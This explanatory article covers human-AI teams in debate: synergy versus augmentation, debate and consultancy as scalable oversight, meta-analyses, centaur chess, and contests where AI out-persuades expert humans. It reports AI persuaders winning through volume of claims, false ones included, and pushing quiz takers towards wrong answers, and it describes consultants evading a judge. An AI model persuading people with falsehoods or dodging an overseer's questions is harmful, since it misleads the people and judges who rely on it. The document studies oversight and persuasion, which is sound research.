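# Human-AI teams in debate: whether they beat humans or AI alone, and what this says about multi-agent systems

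## What is compared, and what counts as beating either alone

A human-AI team is one or more people working with an AI system on the same task. Examples are a doctor reading scans with a classifier and a student preparing a speech with a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that answers in ordinary language). Researchers study such teams in two kinds of debate. In one, people and AI systems argue a case together against an opponent. In the other, AI systems argue and people judge. AI safety researchers study the second kind as a form of scalable oversight, the search for ways people could supervise AI systems whose work they can no longer easily check themselves.

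The claim to test is that a human and an AI together do better than either alone. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, say the team should outperform both members if the assistance is designed well enough. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, is more guarded. Humans and machines have different strengths, which makes a better team possible but not guaranteed, and reviews of the experiments find that on average the team does worse than its better member.

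### The three-arm test

An experiment can settle whether a human-AI team beats either alone only if it measures three conditions, called arms, on the same task: people without the AI, the AI without people, and the two together. Many studies leave out the AI-only arm. The meta-analysis *AutoAnalysis* (2026) pools 1,955 comparisons of human-AI combinations with humans alone, but only 171 of them include a measurement of the AI alone. The rest can show that the AI helped the people, but not that the people improved on what the AI could do alone.

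Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, give the two possible results separate names. Write H for the performance of the human alone, AI for the AI alone and HAI for the combination:

- Augmentation: HAI > H. The combination does better than the human alone.
- Synergy: HAI > max(H, AI). The combination does better than whichever of the two does better alone.

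Suppose a person answers 60% of a set of questions correctly, an AI answers 80%, and the person with the AI's help answers 75%. That is a large augmentation, but it isn't synergy, because anyone who cared only about right answers would do better to use the AI alone.

Augmentation is still the right test in some settings. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that law, ethics or safety may rule out using the AI alone. But they also observe that people who talk about the promise of human-AI teams usually mean synergy, since otherwise they would use the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

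It helps to see where the 75% comes from. Take 100 questions, and suppose that the person's mistakes have nothing to do with the AI's. The questions then divide like this:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Human right | 48 | 12 |
| Human wrong | 32 | 8 |

If the pair also keeps every answer on which both agree, only the 44 disagreements remain to be settled, and the pair must get 27 of them right to reach 75. It could do so by siding with the person on 5 of the 12 questions where the person was right, and with the AI on 22 of the 32 where the AI was right. Compared with the AI alone, the pair then corrects 5 errors but loses 10 right answers (80 + 5 − 10 = 75). Compared with the human alone, it corrects 22 errors and loses 7 right answers (60 + 22 − 7 = 75). Synergy requires a net gain in both comparisons, and here the pair has a net loss of 5 against the AI alone.

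Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, build a formal theory by tracking, case by case, whether the human, the AI and the final decision were right. They derive conditions under which the final decision beats both the human and the AI. In their theory, synergy depends on whether either party can identify and correct the other's errors, and each party's overall accuracy does not determine it.

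The table also gives a ceiling. A pair that settled every disagreement correctly would score 92. If instead the person knew nothing that the AI did not, so that all 60 of the person's right answers fell among the AI's 80, the ceiling would be 80 and no amount of good cooperation could produce synergy by choosing between the two answers. King warns of this overlap in science, where a researcher and a model may have drawn on the same literature and share its mistakes. (There is a way around the ceiling when the task is open-ended. Two authors of an essay can arrive at a paragraph that neither would have written, which is hard to do with a yes-or-no question.)

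A finding of synergy holds for a particular AI system. If a pair scores 85% with an AI that scores 80% alone, and the next version of the AI scores 90% alone, the pair then has to score above 90% for the synergy to remain. King gives the example of "centaur" chess, in which a human and a chess program play as a team, and human input that helped when programs were imperfect may become neutral or harmful as they get stronger.

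### Debate and consultancy

In most of the oversight experiments, two debaters argue for opposing answers to a question, and a judge decides between them. Irving and colleagues proposed this format in 2018 as a way for people to supervise AI systems. The debaters may be people, AI systems or teams.

In an invented example, a tenant in the second year of a long lease wants to know whether she may leave early. The experimenters assign "yes" to one debater and "no" to the other, regardless of which answer each would have chosen. The debaters can read the lease, but the judge can't. In the first round, the "yes" debater quotes clause 14, which lets a tenant leave on two months' notice, while the "no" debater argues that she owes rent for the full term. In the second round, the "no" debater responds by quoting clause 31, which suspends clause 14 for the first three years. The "yes" debater replies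 that landlords rarely enforce clause 31. The judge reads the transcript and chooses "no", which is correct.

Debate rules vary. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), the debaters write their arguments simultaneously in each round, and a tool marks which of their quotations appear in the source text. In an interactive version, the judge can question either side after each round.

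The usual comparison is consultancy, which *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) introduced as a baseline. A single consultant argues for an assigned answer, and the judge may question the consultant before deciding. The experimenters assign the correct answer half of the time, so the judge can't treat the consultant's support for an answer as evidence that it is correct. In the lease case, a consultant assigned "yes" would quote clause 14, and neither the consultant nor the judge would have a reason to bring up clause 31. If the judge asked whether any conditions apply, the consultant might evade the question.

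There are at least two variants worth knowing:

- In open consultancy the consultant chooses which answer to defend. This is closer to how people use a chatbot, which normally argues for the answer it has produced.
- In double consultancy the judge hears a consultant for each answer, but neither consultant sees the other's arguments. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) adds this as a stronger baseline. It separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of rebuttal.

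A finding that debate beats consultancy can't establish augmentation, let alone synergy, because it compares two ways of getting arguments from AI systems and includes neither the human alone nor the AI alone. Testing for both also requires the judge to answer without help, as Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) have their AI judges do in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, and the AI to answer the question directly. Kenton and colleagues also say that consultancy is probably a weak baseline, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half of the time.

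### The places a person can take

A person can enter a debate in three places, and the three arms look different in each.

In a human-AI debating team, a person argues against an opponent with the AI's help. The team is compared with the person arguing alone and the AI arguing alone, ideally against the same opponents and before the same judges.

When a person judges a debate between AIs, the person decides which side is right. In the human-alone arm, the person answers the question without reading a debate. In the AI-alone arm, the AI answers by itself. In the lease case, the debaters have read the lease and the judge hasn't, so an AI that answered honestly would probably do very well, and the judge could add little. Oversight researchers know this, but they want methods that would still work with an AI that nobody can trust to answer honestly. They therefore mostly look for augmentation,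 which means that the debate gets the person closer to the truth than the person could get unaided. Augmentation is a reasonable thing to test for, but finding it is not evidence that the person and the AI together beat the AI alone.

As a co-judge, the person assesses something that an AI also assesses. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In assistance, the person sees the AI's help (a verdict, a critique, or only the evidence it has found) and then decides. In hybridisation, the person and the AI judge separately, and a rule selects or merges their answers, for example by accepting the AI's answer when the AI is confident and the person's otherwise. Assistance can change the person's mind for the worse, which plain hybridisation avoids because the person never sees the AI's judgement.

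### Four results that studies call success

Studies of debate report success in at least four senses:

- The debater wins the judge's vote. Khan and colleagues call the share of such wins the win rate, and they have the debaters swap sides so that an easy assignment doesn't flatter anyone.
- The audience's opinion shifts towards the debater's side. The usual method is to ask listeners for their view before and after.
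- The judge arrives at the true answer. This is judge accuracy, and it requires questions whose answers the experimenters already know.
- The finished text or product is good. Here graders score an essay or a report, or a program has to pass its tests.

A researcher can compute the win rate and the opinion shift without knowing who was right, which makes both measures convenient but is also their weakness. For example, a hypothetical debater might argue 100 cases before a judge, 50 on the correct side and 50 on the wrong side, first without an AI system and then with one.

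| | Wins on the correct side (of 50) | Wins on the wrong side (of 50) | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 40 | 15 | 55% | 75% |
| With AI | 42 | 30 | 72% | 62% |

The judge is right whenever the debater wins on the correct side or loses on the wrong one, so accuracy is 40 + 35 = 75 without the AI and 42 + 20 = 62 with it. The team of debater and AI is a clear success by the first two measures, but it leaves the judge worse informed. If an audience responds to the same arguments as the judge does, its opinion also moves further towards the debater's side, and most of the extra movement is towards false answers.

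If the AI had mainly helped the debater win when arguing the correct side, win rate and accuracy would have risen together. Debate as an oversight method rests on the hope that skill at arguing helps true claims more than false ones, and experiments have to test this.

A team can also succeed in the fourth sense and fail in another, or the reverse. It may win a debate with a speech that graders would score poorly as an essay, or write a good report that leads readers to a false conclusion. So a result about persuasion can't be assumed to hold for the quality of a team's work.

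### Multi-agent systems and people in the loop

An AI agent is a model that works through a task in several steps, often using tools such as web search or code execution. A multi-agent system consists of several model instances that exchange messages to produce one output. For example, one instance might plan a report, another write it and a third check it for mistakes. A human-in-the-loop pipeline is a sequence of automated steps that pauses at least once for a person to check, correct or approve the work.

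"Debate" has two meanings in this research. In multi-agent debate, several model instances read and revise each other's answers over several rounds, usually without an outside judge, to produce a better answer. Debate used for oversight is meant to help a judge who knows less than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues treat the two as separate lines of research, and a result from one does not necessarily hold in the other.

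They do share the assumption that a second party will catch the first party's errors. The critic in a multi-agent system and the reviewer in a pipeline do the job that the "no" debater did with clause 31. Debate experiments can test this assumption against a known right answer, with a record of who raised each objection.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats the human as a verifier questioning a language model, and distinguishes how often a check lets a false claim through from how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. The earlier arithmetic shows another way checking can fail, since a second party that objects to right answers can undo the good it does by objecting to wrong ones.

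The second party can also be weaker in a pipeline than in a debate. A debater has an opponent to beat, whereas a reviewer may have every reason to approve the work. King warns against keeping a person "ceremonially" in the loop and says that a human approver needs enough information, time, authority and competence to intervene. If the critic in a multi-agent system is another copy of the model that wrote the draft, it may miss the same errors, which is the overlap that lowered the ceiling from 92 to 80.

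The three-arm test also applies to systems made only of AI agents, except that the system must beat a single agent given the same total amount of computation. Several agents use more computation than one, and the extra computation might have improved the single agent just as much.

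## What reviews of hundreds of human-AI experiments found

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone have produced two on human-AI teams, one in 2024 and one in October 2026. The two share almost no experiments. In both, people did better with AI help than without it, but human-AI teams did worse on average than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

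### Putting different experiments on one scale

One experiment counts correct diagnoses, another times programmers and a third has graders score essays. To compare them, both meta-analyses use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two conditions in standard deviations (a measure of how much individual scores vary):

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the average score of the human-AI pairs, M₂ is the average score of the baseline, and s is the standard deviation pooled across the two conditions. J shrinks the difference slightly because small samples tend to exaggerate it. It equals 1 − 3/(4N − 9), where N is the total number of participants.

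Suppose 20 people with AI help average 75%, 20 people without it average 60%, and the standard deviation in both groups is 15 points. Then J is 0.98 and g is also 0.98. If the standard deviation were 30 points, the same 15-point gain would give a g of only 0.49, so g doesn't measure the gain in percentage points. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. When a lower number is better, as with errors or completion time, the sign is reversed so that a positive g always favours the pair. For synergy, M₂ is the average for the human alone or the AI alone, whichever is better.

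One experiment often yields several values of g. Suppose researchers compare three versions of an AI assistant with a single group of unaided people. If that group happens to be weak, all three versions look good at once, and counting them as three independent findings would overstate the certainty. Both meta-analyses therefore use a three-level model:

g_ij = μ + u_j + v_ij + e_ij

Here μ is the average effect, u_j is how far experiment j departs from that average, v_ij is how far the i-th comparison departs from its experiment's average, and e_ij is the chance error from testing a limited number of people. In this model, a tenth comparison from the same experiment adds much less information than the first comparison from a new one.

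### The first large answer

Vaccaro and colleagues searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 that reported results for people alone, AI alone and the two together. Of the 5,126 papers their search returned, 74 qualified, and these contained 106 experiments and 370 effect sizes. The pooled estimate for augmentation, the pair's gain over the person alone, was g = 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). For synergy, the pair's gain over its better member, it was g = −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07). If individual scores had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the pair would score nearly 10 points above the unaided person and about 3.5 below the better member. On average, the pair beat its weaker member by a wide margin (g = 1.14).

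The average hides large differences between kinds of experiment:

| Experiments in which | Effect sizes | Synergy (g) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| the human was better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| the AI was better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| the task was a decision | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| the task was to create something | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| human and AI had separate subtasks | 4 | 0.22 | −0.42 to 0.87 |
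| they had no such division of labour | 366 | −0.24 | −0.40 to −0.08 |

The results depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task alone. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), who used the same design and an AI with the same 73% accuracy on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55% and the human-AI pair scored 69%, which was worse than the AI alone. At classifying birds, people alone scored 81% and the pair scored 90%, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues hypothesize that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the AI. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision, so the pattern mostly applies to people accepting or rejecting an AI's advice.

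Augmentation showed the opposite pattern, at 0.74 when the AI was stronger and 0.40 when the human was. This makes sense because a strong AI can help a person a lot even when the person has little to add.

In decision tasks, participants choose among options or give a number, and in creation tasks they produce an open-ended response. With only 34 effect sizes, the gain in creation tasks could be due to chance, but the difference between the two kinds of task is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues think creating something often combines parts that need human knowledge or insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in.

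Only three experiments gave the human and the AI separate subtasks in advance, and their results differ:

- Lee and colleagues (2021) had physical therapists correct the features an AI used to assess patients, after which the AI made the assessment. Accuracy was 93%, against 75% for the therapists and 87% for the AI alone.
- Hemmer and colleagues (2023) built a model that passed an image to a person when it expected the person to do better. Accuracy was 84%, against 67% for people and 75% for the AI.
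- Lai and colleagues (2022) had people edit summaries drafted by an AI. The edited summaries scored 5.5 out of 7, below the 5.8 for summaries that people wrote alone.

The design of the experiments may partly explain the negative average. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-analysed the 74 papers and found that the typical study gave people one session, about 30 trials and no information about whether their answers were right. This gives people little chance to learn when they can rely on the AI. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback. Synergy was 0.12 with feedback and −0.17 without it, which is weak evidence of a difference.

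The difference was larger where the AI also explained its answers. The effect size was 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without it. But the 0.30 figure comes from 24 effect sizes in four studies, and its interval includes zero. As Berger and colleagues acknowledge, none of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those studies could explain the result.

### The same pattern with generative AI

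Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026), in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, point out that most of the experiments behind the 2024 result predate frontier language models and often used simple classifiers, so g = −0.23 may not describe work with current systems. There was also some reason to hope for better results, because synergy rose from −0.56 in studies published in 2020 and −0.47 in 2021 to 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, though the last two figures are statistically indistinguishable from zero.

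*AutoAnalysis* tests this objection because it includes only experiments with generative AI. AI agents search for papers, screen them, read them and extract the numbers, and they repeat this as new papers appear. For the October 2026 release, the agents went through 15,495 records and kept 420 papers with 1,955 effect sizes. Augmentation was g = 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61). Synergy, which the researchers could compute for only 171 effect sizes, was g = −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18).

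So the improvement by year did not carry over to generative AI. The two figures for synergy, −0.23 and −0.35, have overlapping intervals and come from different tasks, so they don't establish that teams got worse. But they make it hard to attribute the 2024 result to older AI.

Augmentation, the team's gain over the unaided human, was again larger where the AI was stronger relative to the human. The AI's lead was concentrated in decision tasks, while people and AI performed more alike in creation tasks. Teams that divided the work did better on both augmentation (p = 0.005) and synergy (p = 0.031). This is a difference between two groups of experiments, so it does not by itself establish that teams with divided work beat their better member. Augmentation was also larger in experiments where the AI gave explanations, whereas explanations had made no significant difference in the 2024 data.

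### How far to trust the averages

The averages combine very different results. In *AutoAnalysis*, 93.8% of the variation in synergy comes from something other than sampling error. In the 2024 data, the true effects have an estimated variance of 1.19, or a standard deviation of about 1.1, which is almost five times the size of the average. Among the 2024 decision tasks scored by accuracy, 140 of 315 effect sizes for synergy (44%) were positive. A negative average is therefore a reason for caution when designing a team, but it doesn't show whether a particular team will fail.

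The synergy estimate for generative AI also rests on only 54 experiments, compared with 451 for augmentation, because most studies did not measure the AI alone. Researchers who measure the AI alone may choose different tasks from those who don't. When Vaccaro and her co-authors removed 8 outlying experiments, the synergy estimate shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but remained clearly negative, so its sign looks more reliable than its size.

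Comparing the pair with whichever of the human or the AI scored higher also puts the pair at a slight disadvantage when the two are about equally good, because the higher score is more likely to have been raised by luck. Publication bias probably makes the pair look better. In both meta-analyses, smaller experiments reported larger augmentation, as would happen if small experiments with disappointing results went unpublished. Neither meta-analysis found clear signs of this pattern for synergy.

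*AutoAnalysis* also leaves out preprints and anything not in English. Peer review takes months, so experiments with the newest models are probably under-represented. A model much stronger than the people it works with could raise or lower the averages for augmentation and synergy.

The pipeline can make mistakes. The researchers checked 30 papers themselves at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check rather than a reliability study. A second AI agent, from a different company's family of models, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions to include or exclude a paper based on its full text. It found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes in a sample of 30 papers, but that doesn't rule out errors in nearly 10% of all the papers.

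The findings about division of labour and explanations need the most caution. The researchers describe these analyses as exploratory. They ran a separate regression for each feature of the experiments and did not correct for the number of tests. A feature with no real influence has a one-in-twenty chance of passing the usual 0.05 threshold, and p = 0.031 for synergy is not far below it. Experiments that divide the work may also differ in their tasks or participants. Still, the effect has the same direction in the 2024 data and a plausible explanation, so division of labour seems the best candidate for a controlled experiment.

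### The chess record

Neither meta-analysis tracks a single task as AI improves. Chess provides such a record, because people have teamed up with engines (chess programs) since before the engines were clearly stronger than humans.

In 1998, a year after losing a match to IBM's computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov introduced Advanced Chess, in which each player consults a chess engine but decides the moves. He drew the first match 3–3 against Veselin Topalov. Both players had engines, so the match did not test whether a human with an engine beats an engine alone.

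Freestyle chess, which allows any combination of people and engines, came closer to a test. In 2005, two amateurs, Steven Cramton and Stephen Zackery, won the first tournament of a well-known online series, in a field that included grandmasters. In a 2010 passage quoted in *Effective Generative AI* (2024), Kasparov concluded that a weak player with a machine and a better process was superior both to a strong computer alone and to a strong player with a machine and a worse process. According to *Modeling the Centaur* (Shoresh, 2024), human-engine teams outperformed both the best humans and the best machines in the tournaments of 2005 to 2008.

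By then engines were stronger than human players. Programs on ordinary desktop computers won matches against a leading player in 2005 and the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, in 2006. If the freestyle results are right, human-engine teams achieved synergy for some years after the AI had overtaken the human, an exception to the pattern in the meta-analyses. A person who loses to an engine may still recognise some positions that the engine misjudges.

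The tournaments were not experiments, though. Entrants brought their own computers and software, so a team could win through better equipment, and nobody measured how well each team's engine played alone on the same machine. An entry built around Hydra, a purpose-built chess machine, won the second tournament, and it is unclear how much a person contributed.

The date when engines alone caught up is also uncertain. In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others found it hard to see any major advantage left for the teams. In 2017 Kasparov still thought that a team with a good operator could beat the best machines. That year an engine won a freestyle tournament in which the best human-engine team came third. One tournament and some expert opinion support a date between 2008 and 2017, but nothing more exact.

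A person would contribute less when paired with a strong chess engine, because overruling it would usually be a mistake. Suppose the engine has the better move in 98 of 100 disagreements. A person who overrules it in ten of them corrects at most two mistakes and introduces at least eight. *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a survey of chess research, argues that people can instead be useful in choosing tools, setting objectives and handling exceptions.

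To test what is still possible, Shoresh simulated chess teams that paired Leela, an engine that learned by playing itself, with Maia, a program trained to imitate human moves. He found high potential for synergy, even when teammates differed in strength. But no people took part, and a human player would still have to work out when to trust which partner.

### Argument as a missing task

Neither meta-analysis gives a separate estimate for debating or for judging debates. The closest task that Berger and colleagues name in the 2024 data is answering questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. This task accounts for 12 of the 370 effect sizes. The questions test reasoning about short passages and arguments, but they are multiple-choice and involve no opponent. *AutoAnalysis* could include a peer-reviewed experiment in which people argue with and without help from a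 language model. It would exclude one that only compares debate with consultancy, because that doesn't test people working alone.

The averages still give a starting expectation for debate. Judging a debate is a decision task in which the person usually makes the final decision and the AI debaters often know more. In the 2024 data, such conditions were associated with strong augmentation and negative synergy. Preparing a speech is a creation task, so the odds of synergy may be better. But the pooled figures combine speed, accuracy and quality, and persuasiveness is different from all three. They also don't account for an opponent, who can win a debate by finding a weak claim that would only lower an essay's grade.

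## Experiments with people and AI systems as debaters

Researchers have run several contests in argument between people and AI systems. These contests measure how well each argues alone, but they don't test teams. No published experiment with current models appears to compare a debater working with an AI to both the same debater alone and the same AI alone. The contests do establish how persuasive a team would have to be to achieve synergy. They also give some idea of why the AI tends to win, which helps us guess how a team would do.

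### AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran the largest contest, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The four experiments ran between October 2025 and May 2026 and included 18,978 text conversations.

In the first three experiments, respondents rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. Each respondent then chatted with a person or an AI, without knowing which, and rated the proposal again. The person or AI had been assigned to raise the rating. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes and had six exchanges. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. Subtracting the control group's change of opinion removes any effect of having a chat and answering the same question twice. Nobody argued the other side, so these experiments tested persuasion rather than debate before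 a judge.

Hackenburg and colleagues tried hard to find people who could beat the AI:

| Persuaders | Number | Preparation and hourly pay | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | none, £12 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice, £140 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 4 days' notice and a qualifying tournament, £24 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
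| Elite debaters | 56 | 21 days' notice and 8 paid hours of research, £30 | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 entrants in a persuasion tournament. The elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies they expected to argue best. On top of their pay, they competed for prizes of up to £1,000 and earned a bonus for each conversation based on how they did relative to the AI.

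The AI persuaders were six models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, instructed to persuade by providing information. On average they moved opinion by about 13 points. The highest estimate for any one person was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 for the AI in the same two experiments. The method behind that estimate pulls extreme scores towards the average, but even without this adjustment, only 3 of 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's result, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance.

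The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Respondents could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after chatting with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by 6.6 pence and the AI by 21.3 pence.

Most of the change in opinion had faded by September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations about policy. Among the people who answered again, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation decision. The AI therefore has a clear lead in a single text conversation, but a much smaller one in lasting influence. The results may also differ in spoken conversations, or when the respondent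 knows the persuader.

### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment tested whether people could catch up. Forty-three of the elite debaters returned and spent about eight hours with a coaching tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could practise against the AI, read its instructions and see how far each of their conversations had shifted the respondent. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in an old transcript.

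After coaching, the debaters wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. But they were only 1.0 point more persuasive than before (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which could be chance, and they remained 4.1 points behind the AI. The comparable gap before coaching was 6.0 points. (The 4.6 in the table is lower because it uses the AI's average across three experiments.)

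Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI with limits on its speed and message length. In the first experiment, the debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds on each, while the AI averaged 294 words and answered in under a second. When the AI had to wait about 92 seconds and write about as much as a debater, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, −1.7 to 1.6).

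Per message, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared expert. It may have been slightly less persuasive, since its conversations averaged 6.4 exchanges, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters. Its advantage came from how much it could write and how quickly. Without the limits, it wrote around 1,900 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 for a coached debater.

### The number of claims

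Hackenburg and colleagues think the extra words persuade mainly because they contain more factual claims. They used an automated system to extract each checkable claim and look it up on the web. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, compared with about 12 for the slowed AI. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. Slowing the AI lowered respondents' ratings most for the strength of its arguments and how much they felt they had learned.

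False claims had about the same association with opinion change as true ones. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well, accounting for 75% of the variation. Respondents were also poor at noticing falsehoods, since the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether they thought their partner had lied or made things up. An opponent who could point out the false claims might change this, but these conversations had no opponent.

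The evidence about the number of claims is weaker than the evidence about speed and length, because the researchers set the AI's speed and length themselves, whereas the number of claims varied along with other features of the conversations. The number of claims also doesn't fully explain the tie. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims than before, an increase of 54%, so they must have made between four and five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. Either each claim is more persuasive when an expert makes it, or something else about the expert's messages compensates for having fewer claims.

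### Earlier and smaller contests

Earlier contests had closer results, perhaps because the models were weaker or because the rules limited how much they could write.

Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, ran 600 debates with 900 Americans. Each participant was assigned a side of a topic such as school uniforms and debated either another person or GPT-4 in timed opening, rebuttal and conclusion stages. In half of the conditions, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Salvi and colleagues measured whether participants moved towards the opponent's side after arguing against it.

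With the personal data, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81.2% compared with a human opponent who had no such data (95% interval 26.0% to 160.7%). Without the data, the odds were 21.9% higher with GPT-4 than with a human, a difference that could easily be chance. Having the data did not make human debaters detectably more persuasive.

The experiment's best-known result is that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive 64.4% of the time. This restates the 81.2% figure, since odds of 1.812 to 1 correspond to a probability of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. But it excludes ties, the cases in which the human and the AI were equally persuasive. If 40 of 100 comparisons were ties, GPT-4 would have been more persuasive in about 39 of the other 60, or 39% of all comparisons. Reason's *AI Chatbots Might Already Be Better Than Humans at Debating* didn't mention that ties were excluded. Gizmodo's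 *AI Gets Really Good at Debating When It Knows Who You Are* wrongly reported that the AI was "64.4% more persuasive", confusing how often it was more persuasive with how much more persuasive it was.

It is also unclear how much the personal data helped. The original article reported that GPT-4 did significantly better with the data than without it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) withdrew this claim in *Author Correction* after finding a calculation error. The corrected difference is not significant (p = 0.07).

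GPT-4 had instructions to write only one or two sentences per stage, and it wrote less than its human opponents. Without personal data, it only matched people, which fits the later finding that an AI loses its lead when it has to be brief. But GPT-4 is also a much older model, so brevity may not be the reason.

Llama 3.1 405B, a model from 2024, also came out about even with experienced debaters in *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026). It faced 20 of them in 100 Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion, and five raters judged each debate without knowing who had written what. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked 6th of 21 on average score. A hundred debates are too few to rule out a slight human advantage. Raters generally scored the model higher for presentation, such as clarity and confidence, but about the same as people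 on most measures of substance, including evidence and originality.

Nobody could say which side was right in these contests. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) instead used quiz questions and forecasts with known answers. A persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for success, argued for the correct answer to some questions and the wrong answer to others. Quiz takers earned money for being right.

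| | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the persuader's answer when it was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

Claude's lead was larger when it argued for a wrong answer. Its lead started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question over the ten questions, while the human persuaders' success stayed level. The decline was clear only when Claude argued for wrong answers. People seem to have learned that Claude was unreliable, since quiz takers who stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed its advice less often afterwards (60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%). A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, although it did better when arguing for wrong answers.

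Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude persuaded people by sounding certain, because it used more words like "completely" and "totally", and these words were correlated with success. Hackenburg and colleagues tested the same explanation and found that their AI persuaders used fewer such words than people did. The amount of text seems to explain the results of both studies better. Claude wrote about 70 words per question and the human persuaders about 14, although Liu and colleagues' test of whether length explained the difference in persuasiveness was inconclusive.

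### When a person must write or approve every message

None of these contests let people use AI while they argued. Salvi et al. and Liu et al. prohibited it, and Hackenburg et al. disabled copying and pasting. Any conclusion about human-AI teams from these results is therefore an inference, and it depends on what the person on the team has to do.

Suppose first that the person reads the AI's suggestions but writes every message. At the elite debaters' pace, a message as long as the AI's would take nearly nine minutes to write. The team would have to send much shorter messages, losing most of what gave the AI its lead. It might still beat the person working alone if the AI supplied better facts. But the slowed AI only tied with coached experts, so there is little reason to expect the team to beat an AI that can write freely.

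If the person only approves what the AI writes, the team can keep the long messages, but someone who reads 240 words a minute would need about 75 seconds to read each one. Hackenburg and colleagues limited speed and length together, so their experiment can't separate the effect of a delay from the effect of writing less. If length matters more, as the explanation based on claims suggests, an approving team could perform almost as well as the AI alone. To achieve synergy, the person would also have to improve the messages enough to more than offset the effect of the delay.

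Checking the facts would add about three minutes per message, since the AI made about six claims in each and a check might take 30 seconds. The team would become more truthful but probably no more persuasive, because false claims worked about as well as true ones. If the person deleted false claims without finding replacements, the team might become less persuasive. In that case, a rule that rewards only persuasion would penalise the person for careful work.

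A person might contribute trust to a human-AI team, even without improving the text. The persuaders in these experiments were strangers to their audience, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not hold against persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts. The same AI draft could be more persuasive coming from a friend or a doctor than from an unknown chatbot.

### How people edit AI-written arguments

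When a person's role is to approve an AI's draft, the team can do better than the AI alone only if the person makes useful changes. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, studied what people do with an AI draft. In the main experiment, 1,501 people in Britain each gave their opinions on three political proposals and wrote a paragraph about each. An AI then wrote a paragraph from the person's rating, bullet points or full text, and the person edited it until it reflected their opinion.

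Participants edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs, and mostly made small changes. In 63% of cases, they preferred the AI paragraph to the one they had written. They had little at stake, and someone preparing for an important debate would probably edit more. Still, the participants' contribution to these texts was often limited to the first input and a final approval.

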